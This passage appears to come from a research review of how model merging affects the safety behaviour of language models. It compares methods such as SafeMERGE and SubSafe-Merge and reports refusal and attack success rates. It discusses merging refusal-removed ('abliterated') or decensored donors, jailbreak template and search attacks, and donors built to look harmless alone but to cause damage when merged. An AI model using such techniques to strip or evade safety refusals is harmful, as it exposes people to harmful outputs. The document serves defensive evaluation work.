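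Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea during training in *AsFT*, by penalizing the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. They argue that harmful updates lie in this orthogonal part, because their cosine with the alignment direction averaged only 0.0006 in Llama-2-7B. This is weak evidence, since almost any update would be nearly orthogonal to one fixed direction. The random directions used as a baseline had a higher cosine, 0.0085, but a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with independent random entries would typically give about 0.0002, so it is unclear what this baseline represents.

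The penalty cut unsafe answers from 21.5 to 4.1 percent without lowering task accuracy, averaged over training sets with different shares of harmful data. But nearly all of an update is orthogonal to the alignment direction, so the penalty also limits the update's total length, which could account for much of the improvement.

### Blending in a safety-tuned adapter

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same matrix C and the same cosine test, but replaces the projection with a weighted average. For each matrix that fails the test, the method averages the capability adapter's update with that of a second adapter, trained to give safe answers to harmful requests. The capability adapter typically gets 70 or 80 percent of the weight.

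The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, for models fine-tuned on grade-school math:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With Safe LoRA | With SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

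SafeMERGE was safer than Safe LoRA on all four models, and its math accuracy was never more than half a point below the fine-tuned model's. Three of the merged models were also safer than the chat model was before any fine-tuning. Protecting existing safety behavior can't make a model safer than it was originally, so the second adapter must have added new safety behavior. SafeMERGE therefore merges in a safety vector, and its success is only weak evidence that the cosine test finds the directions refusal depends on.

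The choice of matrices seems to affect math skill. Blending more of them made the models safer but worse at math. When Djuhera and colleagues selected matrices by the distance between the original and projected updates instead of the cosine, Llama-3.1's math accuracy fell from 78.2 to 42.1 percent, and 17.4 percent of its answers were still unsafe. They tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

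### Deleting the part along refusal

Ma and colleagues' SubSafe-Merge does the reverse of Safe LoRA. It removes the part of a task vector that overlaps with a safety subspace and adds the rest to the aligned base model.

The subspace is the one described earlier, which comes from a public copy of the base with its refusals edited out (an "abliterated" copy). The standard edit removes the refusal direction u from what the weight matrices write, replacing W with W − uuᵀW. The difference from the original weights is uuᵀW, which writes only to u. With the k leading left singular vectors of this difference in each layer as the columns of a matrix U, the projected task vector is

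Δ̃ = (I − UUᵀ)Δ

The projected update adds nothing to the output along the protected directions. The null-space methods in earlier sections instead multiply Δ on the right, so the update doesn't change the output for protected inputs.

To check that the subspace matters for refusal, Ma and colleagues removed its leading direction from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The static ASR rose from 0.20 to 0.64, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. This test largely repeats the edit that defined the subspace, so it confirms only that refusal depends on this direction.

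### Energy fractions and chance

Ma and colleagues measured what fraction of each capability vector's energy lies in the safety subspace. For math, the fraction was 0.0012 on Qwen and Mistral and 0.0011 on Llama. For code, medicine, finance and law adapters on Qwen, it was 0.0011 or 0.0012. For a donor with its refusals removed, it was 0.993 on Qwen and 0.992 on Mistral and Llama.

The chance value, k/m, depends on how many directions the subspace has. The main experiments use k = 8, and the energy fractions appear to as well, since the donor's figures match the paper's energy shares for the top eight directions. Many of Qwen's matrices have 3,584 outputs, which gives a chance value of 8/3,584, or about 0.0022. Its other matrices have between 512 and 18,944 outputs, with chance values from 0.016 down to 0.0004. The total would be lower still if it also counted energy in matrices that the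 refusal edit did not change.

An energy fraction of 0.0012 is therefore about what a random vector would have. Ma and colleagues correctly describe genuine skills as orthogonal to the safety subspace, but the measurement doesn't show that skills are more orthogonal to it than a random vector would be. A random-looking energy fraction also predicts behavior poorly. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates had equally unremarkable fractions in their candidate subspaces.

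Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the value of 0.99 is high partly by construction, because the donor comes from the same kind of edit as the subspace. On Qwen, the eight leading directions hold 99.4 percent of the energy of the difference that defines them, which is almost exactly the donor's figure. The value therefore mainly shows that eight directions describe this edit well. The gap between 0.001 and 0.99 separates vectors unrelated to the edit from the edit itself, which is much easier than separating safe donors from dangerous ones.

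### The donor that projection repairs

SubSafe-Merge works well on this donor. When Ma and colleagues merged it into Qwen without projection, using a coefficient of 0.6, the static ASR rose from 0.20 to 0.46. With projection, the ASR was 0.18 and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 0.80. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, projection lowered the static ASR from 0.31 to 0.18, close to the base model's 0.17. On Mistral-7B, projection lowered the static ASR from 0.59 to 0.48, the same as the base model's, but the projected merge was about as vulnerable to adaptive attacks as the unprojected one.

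But this is an easy case, because projection removes almost the entire donor vector. It leaves 0.7 percent of the energy, or about 8 percent of the vector's length, so the merged model is nearly the base again. The donor also had no math skill to add, since the base already scored 0.80. Ma and colleagues show that projection beats a smaller merge coefficient (at 0.2, the static ASR was still 0.27), but leaving the donor out would have given the same safety and math scores.

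A harder test would use a donor that combines a wanted skill with the refusal edit, such as an abliterated math model. Based on the geometry, projection should remove the edit and keep about 99.9 percent of the math vector's energy. If it did, SubSafe-Merge would have a real use, because leaving out the donor or scaling it down could not achieve the same result.

Ma and colleagues also compared SubSafe-Merge with a simpler baseline that deletes the donor's whole update in every matrix where the overlap is high. The baseline deleted the updates in 57 of 339 matrices and performed about equally well, with a static ASR of 0.17. Ma and colleagues call it SafeMERGE, but the published SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues, selects matrices with a *low* cosine and blends them with a safety-tuned adapter. The comparison therefore does not show how SubSafe-Merge performs against the published method.

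### Donors that projection misses

The same paper reports several donors for which the method fails or only partly works. The table shows static ASR for merges into Qwen, whose own static ASR is 0.20:

| Donor | Energy in the safety subspace | Plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed by the same recipe | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Refusal removed by another recipe | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
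| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0.034 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Decensored by ordinary training | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The instruction-tuned donor is a LoRA adapter that Ma and colleagues trained on Alpaca, which by design contains no harmful requests. A well-meaning developer might merge a donor like this. Its energy fraction of 0.034 is small but about 15 times the chance value of 0.0022, so the vector overlaps with the safety subspace more than expected by chance. Removing that component did not reduce the damage at all, whether the subspace had one direction or eight. The harm must have come from the other 97 percent of the vector's energy.

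Projection fails more seriously on the decensored donor. Its creators trained it on examples and preferences until it stopped refusing, and by itself it fulfils 63 percent of harmful requests. Its task vector is only 12 percent as long as the refusal edit and has no more energy in the safety subspace than a math vector. Still, it did as much damage as the refusal edit at the same merge coefficient. It raised the static ASR by 27 points, and projection reversed only 2 of them.

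The donor made with another recipe fell between these extremes. About a third of its energy was in the subspace, and removing that third reversed roughly half of the rise in static ASR. Ma and colleagues conclude that the repair scales with overlap. The table is consistent with this conclusion but includes only a few donors.

They also surveyed six public Qwen checkpoints advertised as uncensored or abliterated, and tested each without merging it. Overlap was a poor guide to danger:

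| Energy in the safety subspace | Static ASR of the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.003 | 0.21 |
| 0.002 | 0.42 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 |

No threshold separates the one checkpoint that still refuses about as often as the base (0.21) from the others. A longer task vector is not necessarily more harmful either: that checkpoint's vector is almost as long as the refusal edit, while the dangerous one in the last row is about an eighth as long. The version of a checkpoint also matters, since two releases by the same developer have fractions of 0.32 and 0.003.

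Ordinary capability vectors can fail the same way. The math vector for Mistral has an energy fraction of 0.0012, but merging it raised the static ASR from 0.48 to 0.65.

### Why low overlap is not a certificate

SubSafe-Merge prevents an update from writing to the refusal direction, but the strength of refusal also depends on what the existing weights write there. As in the earlier two-layer example, a donor can weaken the refusal signal by changing a layer that feeds into it, and projection would leave that donor's update unchanged.

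A donor can also leave the refusal signal intact and strengthen a competing one, as the skill update does in the earlier two-by-two example. Either mechanism could weaken refusal while the energy fraction stays near zero. Ma and colleagues did not determine which one operated in the decensored donor.

Low overlap does not certify that a merge is safe, since the decensored donor has low overlap and still causes damage. It is also not strong statistical evidence of safety, because nearly any vector unrelated to the refusal edit should have low overlap. In the survey, the three checkpoints with fractions of 0.003 or less had static ASRs from 0.21 to 0.63.

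High overlap is more informative, because a random vector would almost never have it, but it doesn't show whether the donor weakens or strengthens refusal. A donor that adds to the refusal signal along u could also have an energy fraction of 0.99, and SubSafe-Merge would delete its benefit. The projection therefore suits the narrow purpose of removing a known kind of refusal edit from a donor that a developer wants for some other skill.

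Ma and colleagues themselves point out that screening donors with harmful requests is more sensitive than the weight-based test. Those requests would have exposed the decensored donor before any merge, though the weight-based test needs no prompts. Testing donors one by one can still miss attacks, because attackers can build donors that look harmless separately and cause damage only when merged.

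## What happens to refusal when capabilities are merged in

The most direct way to test the argument for safe merging is to merge a capability vector into an aligned model and count how many harmful requests the merged model fulfils. In published tests, some merged models refused about as reliably as the aligned model, while others fulfilled three times as many harmful requests. The outcome depends on the donor model, the base model and the wording of the requests.

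### The first measurements

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, was the first to evaluate the alignment of merged models. They merged general chat models, which refuse most harmful requests, with public expert models for a particular subject. Their alignment score is the percentage of answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged safe. Unlike with the ASR, a higher score is better.

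| Model | Mistral and a STEM expert | Llama-3 and a biology expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Expert alone | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| TIES merge, settings from a manual search | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| TIES merge, settings tuned on subject questions | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| TIES merge, settings tuned on subject questions and refusals | 78.1 | 96.0 |

Every merge was less safe than the chat model in it. The loss came from ordinary experts with a benign purpose and weak refusal, which are the "bad" models in the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Because none of the experts was as well aligned as the chat models, the study can't separate the effect of the added skill from the effect of the missing refusals.

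Alignment loss can also come from the merge settings rather than a bad donor. In a merge of three models with alignment scores of 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0, tuning the settings on subject questions alone gave a score of 49.1, well below the worst of the three. Adding refusals to the tuning data raised it to 76.6. Both merges used the same donors, so the angles between the original weight changes were the same, and only the merge coefficients and TIES settings differed.

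Even a change unrelated to safety had a large effect on alignment. When Hammoud and colleagues tuned the Llama-3 merge on real biology questions instead of generated ones, alignment rose from 79.8 to 89.7, although biology accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. A developer who measured only biology accuracy would hardly notice the difference between the two merges.

The absolute scores are less certain than the comparisons. Ma and colleagues later found that a newer version of the same classifier labels too many answers unsafe, with unsafe rates 10 to 40 points higher in their tests.

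### Diluting the safety training

Some of this loss may have required no interference at all. Hammoud and colleagues compute each expert's vector by subtracting the chat model's weights, whether or not the expert started from that chat model. Suppose it started from the pretrained model instead. Let P be the pretrained weights, A the change that turned them into the chat model, and S the change that turned them into the expert. A merge with coefficient λ is then

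(P + A) + λ[(P + S) − (P + A)] = P + (1 − λ)A + λS

At λ = 0.5, the merge removes half of A, which includes the safety training, even if A and S are exactly orthogonal. Subtracting P from the expert and adding only λS to the chat model would instead leave all of A in place, though S could still weaken refusal.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own pretrained version. As the share of pretrained weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to about the pretrained models' level. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal, but the result shows that diluting a chat model's weights can reduce safety even when the merge has no capability vector that could conflict with it.

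The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. This is plausible but doesn't follow from mixing the weights, because a merged model's behavior need not fall between the behaviors of its sources. The three-model merge that scored 49.1 is an example.

### 120 merges with three aligned bases

Ma and colleagues' SkillSafe-Bench avoids this kind of dilution because its math vector comes from fine-tuning the aligned base itself. The main experiment merges each of three bases separately with each of two donors from the last section, the math LoRA and the public copy of the base with its refusals removed. It uses four merging methods and five merge coefficients, which gives 120 merged models.

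The table shows the static ASR with task arithmetic, in percent, for the 400 HarmBench requests, under the same two-classifier rule as before.

| Base | Donor | No merge | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals removed | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
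| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals removed | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals removed | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

On Qwen and Llama, the math donor didn't raise the ASR at any coefficient. On Mistral, which fulfilled almost half of the requests before any merge, it raised the ASR to 65.2 percent, the same as the donor without refusals. That may be near the ceiling, since the least safe Qwen checkpoints in the earlier survey fulfilled 61 to 68 percent of requests on their own.

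Ma and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned base stays aligned when merged with a benign donor, while any merge can reduce the alignment of a weakly aligned base. The results for the three bases fit this conclusion, but only one of them is weakly aligned, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The type of benign donor also matters. On Qwen, a code donor left the attack success rate nearly unchanged at 24 percent, while the donor trained on general instructions raised it to 28 percent.

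### Why the math merges looked safer

It would be surprising if training on math problems taught a model to refuse, and Ma and colleagues trace most of the apparent gain in refusal to how they scored requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench normally checks whether an answer reproduces the protected text word for word, but they used their two classifiers instead. In the 50-request subset they also used for attacks, the classifiers flagged 21 percent of the copyright answers from the bases and math merges, while HarmBench's check flagged none.

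The math donor probably left static refusal roughly unchanged on the two strongly aligned bases. Even a lower ASR would not have proved that the models refused more often, because useless answers also lower it.

### Merging methods and coefficients

For any given base, donor and coefficient, the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the effect comes from the task vector rather than the merging method.

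With only one donor, however, the methods have little to disagree about. TIES exists largely to settle conflicts of sign between donors, and here there are none. Averaging the base and the fine-tuned model with weights 1 − λ and λ gives exactly the same result as task arithmetic:

(1 − λ) × base + λ × (base + τ) = base + λτ

The agreement therefore says little about merges of several donors, where the methods could give very different results.

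Averaging a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its refusals with the aligned model it was trained from is a remedy that takes little compute. In the same equation, this means choosing a λ below 1. How well it works depends on how quickly the damage grows with λ, which differs greatly between the two cases in the table.

With the donor without refusals on Llama, the increase in ASR at coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 was 3, 21, 38 and 58 percent of the full increase at λ = 1. This is close to the 4, 16, 36 and 64 percent that growth with the square of λ would give, as in the Fisher formula for the safety loss. With the math donor on Mistral, the increase was already 81 percent of the full one at λ = 0.4. Lowering the coefficient to 0.4 would remove more than half of the donor's update but only about a fifth of the damage. (The ASR is a different quantity from the safety loss, so neither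 case tests the formula itself.)

### What plain requests miss

An ASR of zero can also be misleading. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tests all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific Llama-2 models, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the merges fulfilled any of the harmful requests in AdvBench when the requests were put plainly. The paper concludes that merging does not significantly compromise safety.

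The result shows that refusal does not collapse on such requests. But a model can keep refusing by a smaller margin, as in the earlier two-output example, and detecting this takes harder requests.

Ma and colleagues therefore attacked some of their merges in several ways. In one attack, they searched for a prompt that works against the specific model. In another, they tried a small set of public jailbreak templates, which are fixed ways of disguising a request, and kept the answer with the least refusal. The table shows ASRs in percent for the bases and for math merges at λ = 0.6. The attacks used 50 requests, so differences of ten points or so could easily be due to chance.

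| Model | Plain requests | Search attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 48 | 76 |
| with math | 10 | 28 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 20 | 54 |
| with math | 14 | 10 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| with math | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| with math | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 22 | – |
| with math | 8 | 12 | 22 to 24 |

(The last figure is the range over several coefficients.)

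On plain requests, the math merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama look about equally safe. Under the template attack, the Qwen merges fulfilled 66 to 76 percent of requests, depending on the coefficient, and the Llama merges only 22 to 24 percent. Gemma is the most extreme case, because it was the safest of all the models on plain requests, yet the templates still succeeded against its merge 60 percent of the time.

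The difference between Qwen and Llama seems solid. It also appeared with the search attack and with an attack in which another language model writes the prompts. Giving the search attack five times the budget raised its success rate to 40 percent against the Qwen merge but left it at 12 percent against the Llama merge. The ordering also held when Ma and colleagues used only the HarmBench classifier, which agreed better with their own labels than the other classifier did.

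For the math merges of Qwen2.5-7B, the search attack raised the ASR by an average of 17 points over plain versions of the same requests, and by 25 points when the copyright requests were excluded. The scoring problem with copyrighted text therefore doesn't explain the gap between plain and attacked requests either.

Ma and colleagues had planned to claim a general gap between static and adaptive safety if the average gap was clearly above 15 points. But the gap was large for some base models and close to zero for others, so they now claim only that static safety doesn't predict how well a model withstands attack. The results support this narrower claim.

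### How much of the weakness comes from merging

Most of the weakness in the math merges was already in the aligned base models. The attack templates broke the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B 76 percent of the time, at least as often as they broke any of its math merges, and the unmerged Gemma 64 percent of the time. It would therefore be wrong to count the attack results for these models as damage from merging.

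Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception. Its ASR under the template attack rose from 54 to 70 percent after the math merge. But that is a difference of 8 requests out of 50, and its ASR under the search attack fell from 20 to 10 percent.

Donors that had lost their own refusals did make the merged model easier to attack, at least where the base had some robustness to lose. Merging such a donor into Phi-4-mini raised the attack success rate (ASR) under templates from 16 to 72 percent. On Mistral, the same kind of merge raised the ASR under the search attack from 50 to 68 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR under templates was 72 percent after the merge, no higher than for the base.

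Which models are weak also depends on the attack. The search attack almost never broke Gemma's math merge, which the templates broke easily, but it broke Phi-4-mini's merge more than twice as often as the templates did. A model that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to another. Ma and colleagues treat all their figures for adaptive attacks as lower bounds, because a stronger attacker could do better.

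An attacker doesn't necessarily have to adapt to the model to find this weakness. A single fixed template broke the Qwen math merge 74 percent of the time, slightly more often than the whole set did. The set can do worse because a simple rule picks which answer to score. Much of what plain tests miss therefore comes from disguised requests, and a developer could catch some of it with a fixed test set. Song and Zheng likewise call for adversarial testing of merged models alongside ordinary benchmarks.

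### Merges that include a safety donor

Other studies treat safety as one of the skills to be merged. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes each of eight Llama and Gemma models separately on instruction following, math, languages, code and safety, then merges the five specialists for each base model. It measures safety with three tests of refusal, one of which uses jailbreak prompts, and a fourth test that checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

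This could have been the most useful evidence on whether safety survives a merge with several skills, but the published results are averages over all five. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a task-arithmetic merge kept an average of 90.0 percent of the specialists' performance. Safety could have held up as well as the other skills, or it could have fallen to half the specialist's score while the other four stayed intact, and the average would be the same.

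Such averages may hide a loss. He and colleagues report an average of 72.9 percent for task arithmetic on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B. In the *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* results described earlier, which use the same base model, a task-arithmetic merge kept only about half of the safety expert's score. The two experiments may differ in other respects, so this is only a hint.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from SkillSafe-Bench's) reports safety separately. It uses a chat model as the safety donor and merges it with math and code experts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, in percent, for each model and for task-arithmetic merges.

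| Model family | Chat model | Math expert | Code expert | Chat and math | Chat and code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.5 | 42.0 | 61.3 | 26.5 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.8 | 46.0 | – | 55.8 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.3 | 45.8 | 15.5 | 31.8 | 37.0 | 35.0 |

The Llama-3 merges fall between the chat model and the experts in safety, as one would expect if a less safe donor makes the merge less safe. But the 13-billion-parameter merge of chat and code fulfilled 37.0 percent of harmful requests, more than either of its sources, and a second safety test gave the same ordering. A less safe donor can't explain that result, so something in the combination itself must have weakened refusal.

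### Making the updates exactly orthogonal

LED-Merging is also a test of enforced orthogonality, although its creators do not describe it that way. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for each task, keeps those that are important in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and then drops any that are important for more than one task. The remaining updates share no nonzero entries, so they are exactly orthogonal.

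On Mistral-7B, the last step lowered the ASR from 63.0 to 16.0 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 72.9 to 50.3 percent, almost exactly the chat model's 50.2 percent. This loss of math skill makes the lower ASR weaker evidence that orthogonal updates protect refusal. Some of the new skill did survive on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the merged model scored 14.2 percent, compared with 9.7 for the chat model and 27.3 for the math expert.

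The method makes the updates orthogonal and also deletes part of each one. The experiment has no control that deletes the same number of weights without removing the shared positions, so the fall in ASR could come from either change. Preserving the chat model's refusals would also not explain why the merged model has an ASR of 16.0 percent when the chat model alone has 54.8 percent. The merge must have changed how the model responds to harmful requests in some other way.

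One possible explanation is general damage to the model. The Llama-3 chat model scored 81.1 percent on the grade-school problems before merging and the math expert scored 79.0 percent, but the LED merge of the two scored 49.9 percent. The other methods that gave usable answers scored 55 to 60 percent. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that a merged model can seem safe because it has stopped following instructions, and they mark the merges where they saw this happen. A milder loss of ability could also make a model seem somewhat safer than it is.

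They also measured the overlap between the most important neurons for safety and those for math or code. For the top 20 percent in each layer of the Llama-3 models, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. They found considerable overlap, mostly in the attention layers. The baseline for this ratio is about 0.11, which two random selections of 20 percent would give. A high ratio is compatible with a low cosine, because two task vectors can change the same weights and still be orthogonal if the products of their changes to each weight sum to zero.

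Merging can also restore refusals that an expert model has lost. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) combined the vectors of Llama-3 experts in medicine and finance with an alignment vector. This made the experts substantially safer, with little or no loss of performance in their fields. As with SafeMERGE, the added safety comes from another model.

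### Refusal and overlap side by side

The table lists the main results alongside any measurements of overlap from each study. Where a study tried several merges, the first two rows show results for TIES with a manual search, and the other rows show results for task arithmetic, with λ = 0.6 in SkillSafe-Bench.

| Study | Donor | Aligned model | Before and after, in percent | Overlap with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
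| Hammoud and colleagues | STEM expert | Mistral-7B | Safe answers: 91.5 to 72.7 | Not measured |
| Hammoud and colleagues | Biology expert | Llama-3-8B | Safe answers: 97.9 to 89.3 | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | Math adapter | Qwen2.5-7B | ASR: 19.5 to 10.0 | Energy fraction 0.0012 |
| Ma and colleagues | Math adapter | Llama-3.1-8B | ASR: 17.0 to 7.7 | Energy fraction 0.0011 |
| Ma and colleagues | Math adapter | Mistral-7B | ASR: 48.3 to 65.0 | Energy fraction 0.0012 |
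| Ma and colleagues | Refusals removed | Qwen2.5-7B | ASR: 19.5 to 46.0 | Energy fraction 0.993 |
| He and colleagues | Four skills and a safety donor | Llama and Gemma, 2B to 9B | No separate safety score | Not measured |
| Ma, Liu and colleagues | Math and code experts | Llama-3-8B | ASR: 21.5 to 32.0 | Shared important neurons |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Medicine and finance experts, with an alignment vector | Llama-3 | Safety improved | Model similarity |

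The three math rows come closest to directly testing the orthogonality argument for an aligned base. The donors learned the same skill, and their energy fractions in the safety subspace are nearly identical. Yet the ASR rose by 17 points on Mistral and stayed flat or fell on Qwen and Llama, so the energy fraction can't explain why the outcomes differ.

Ma and colleagues also tried to use the overlap and other features of the task vectors to predict how much a merge would raise the adaptive ASR on a base left out of the fit. The predictions were no better than chance. With only three bases and two donors, though, the test could have missed a relationship unless it was very strong.

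None of these studies reports how merging in a reasoning model, like the ones in *RAIN-Merging* and M2A, affects refusal. SkillSafe-Bench includes reasoning in its design, but its experiments so far don't cover it. A reasoning model could affect refusal differently from a small math adapter, because it changes how the merged model begins its answer, and refusal depends heavily on the first few words.

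## Honesty, harm recognition and other behaviors besides refusal

A merged model can keep refusing harmful requests but lose other safety behaviors. The clearest example is a pair of Gemma models from Choudhary and colleagues, one for grading harm and one for refusing jailbreaks. Their task vectors are nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity of 0.011), but no merge of the two models did both jobs.

### Refusal displaces harm grading

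The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model graded correctly and the percentage of jailbreaks that it refused. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the refusal model had no more training data than the grading model. DARE-TIES combines DARE with the sign rule of TIES.

| Model | Grading | Refusal | Grading, matched data | Refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
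| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, the merges kept most of the refusal but almost none of the grading. They also refused 19 to 27 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 percent for the original model. All four merges would have seemed successful to a developer who tested only jailbreaks.

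A model that refuses a prompt has not graded it, so the low accuracy could mean either that the merged models no longer recognize harm or that they recognize it and refuse instead of giving a grade. Distinguishing these explanations would take more than the accuracy score, such as the probes that Cao and colleagues used on fine-tuned models. Choudhary and colleagues' measurements support the claim that grading collapsed, which is narrower than the collapse of recognition they describe.

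### The length of a task vector

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in length between the two vectors. They trained the refusal model on almost 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector.

This matters most for TIES, because its sign rule favors larger changes. The refusal vector's sign prevailed in 73.5 percent of sign conflicts. Such conflicts are common even when the cosine is near zero, because two random vectors disagree in sign on about half of their entries.

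Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a formula for the effect of length. If two task vectors are exactly orthogonal and the shorter one is δ times as long as the longer one, their sum has these cosines with the two vectors:

cosine with the longer vector = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cosine with the shorter vector = δ/√(1 + δ²)

If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the grading vector, the merged update has a cosine of 0.98 with the refusal vector and 0.22 with the grading vector, so it points almost exactly in the refusal direction. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model behaves like the donor with the longer vector and loses the other donor's skill.

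That conclusion also assumes that the long vector changes the outputs on inputs where the short vector's skill is needed. If the short vector is (1, 0) and the long one is (0, 5), their sum is (1, 5), which still contains the whole short vector. Greater length makes interference between the vectors worse but does not create it, at least when the merge simply adds them.

The experiments in *DisTaC* show that task vectors of unequal length harm merging. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks and trained one of them with ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. The merged model's average accuracy fell from 70.4 to 63.6 percent with task arithmetic and from 74.0 to 59.1 percent with TIES. The researchers then shrank the long vector to the average length of the others and briefly trained that model to reproduce its original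 answers, which brought accuracy back to 70.0 and 73.1 percent. They recommend shrinking the longer vector rather than stretching the shorter one, because tripling a task vector's length left every model less accurate than before fine-tuning.

### What the matched-data run leaves open

For the second run, Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to about 9,000 examples. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10 to 0.002 percent. With plain averaging, grading fell slightly, from 12.7 to 10.5 percent, when it should have recovered if the length gap alone had caused the collapse.

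Only DARE-TIES received a better grade than before. Its accuracy was still only 20.0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and its refusal rate returned to about that of the original model. The researchers interpret the run as causal support for the role of task vector length, but the support is weak because the new refusal model also refused less on its own, and they do not report the length of its task vector.

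A cleaner test would rescale the two original vectors to equal length before merging them, with no new training. Choudhary and colleagues leave this to future work.

Part of the loss may occur without interference, because plain averaging halves the grading vector. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that merging changes the length of task vectors, so the features a skill depends on are stronger or weaker than in the specialist model. Adding half the grading vector by itself to the base model would show how much of the 64-point drop comes from halving. The refusal vector evidently worked well at half strength, but grading in a fixed format could be more fragile.

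The researchers also looked for the attention heads that each model needs. Grading needed 76 of the 104 heads and refusal needed 63, with 46 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would also share about 46, so the overlap isn't evidence of a special conflict. With the full data, the merged models couldn't grade even though they still relied on 49 to 65 percent of the heads that grading needed, so keeping many of these heads in use was not enough to preserve the behavior.

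### Honesty as avoiding hallucination

The main merging study with an honesty score is by Yang and colleagues, who used HaluEval-Wild, a hallucination test on which higher scores are better. They trained five donors from each of two chat models, using preference data for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. They then merged the five donors with 13 methods.

| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
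|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Honesty donor | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Range of all five donors | 53.3 to 56.0 | 50.6 to 65.2 |
| Plain average of the donors | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Task Singular Vectors | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Range of all 13 merges | 53.0 to 59.3 | 56.1 to 61.8 |

On Llama, 12 of the 13 merges scored higher than the chat model, and several beat every donor. On Mistral, all 13 scored lower than the chat model, so the honesty donor's gain disappeared. Interference need not be the cause, because the plain average of the five Mistral donors' weights scored slightly higher than the donors' mean score of 59.3. One donor, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored only 50.6 and could account for much of the loss.

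Making the donors' directions orthogonal, as Task Singular Vectors does, did not clearly help. The method scored 1.6 points below the plain average on Llama and 0.5 points above it on Mistral. The main comparison does not relate the scores to the angles between the original task vectors.

These scores measure something closer to factual accuracy than to honesty as Ren and colleagues define it, because a hallucination test also penalizes sincere mistakes. On Llama, the helpfulness donor even scored slightly higher than the honesty donor (55.0 versus 54.7).

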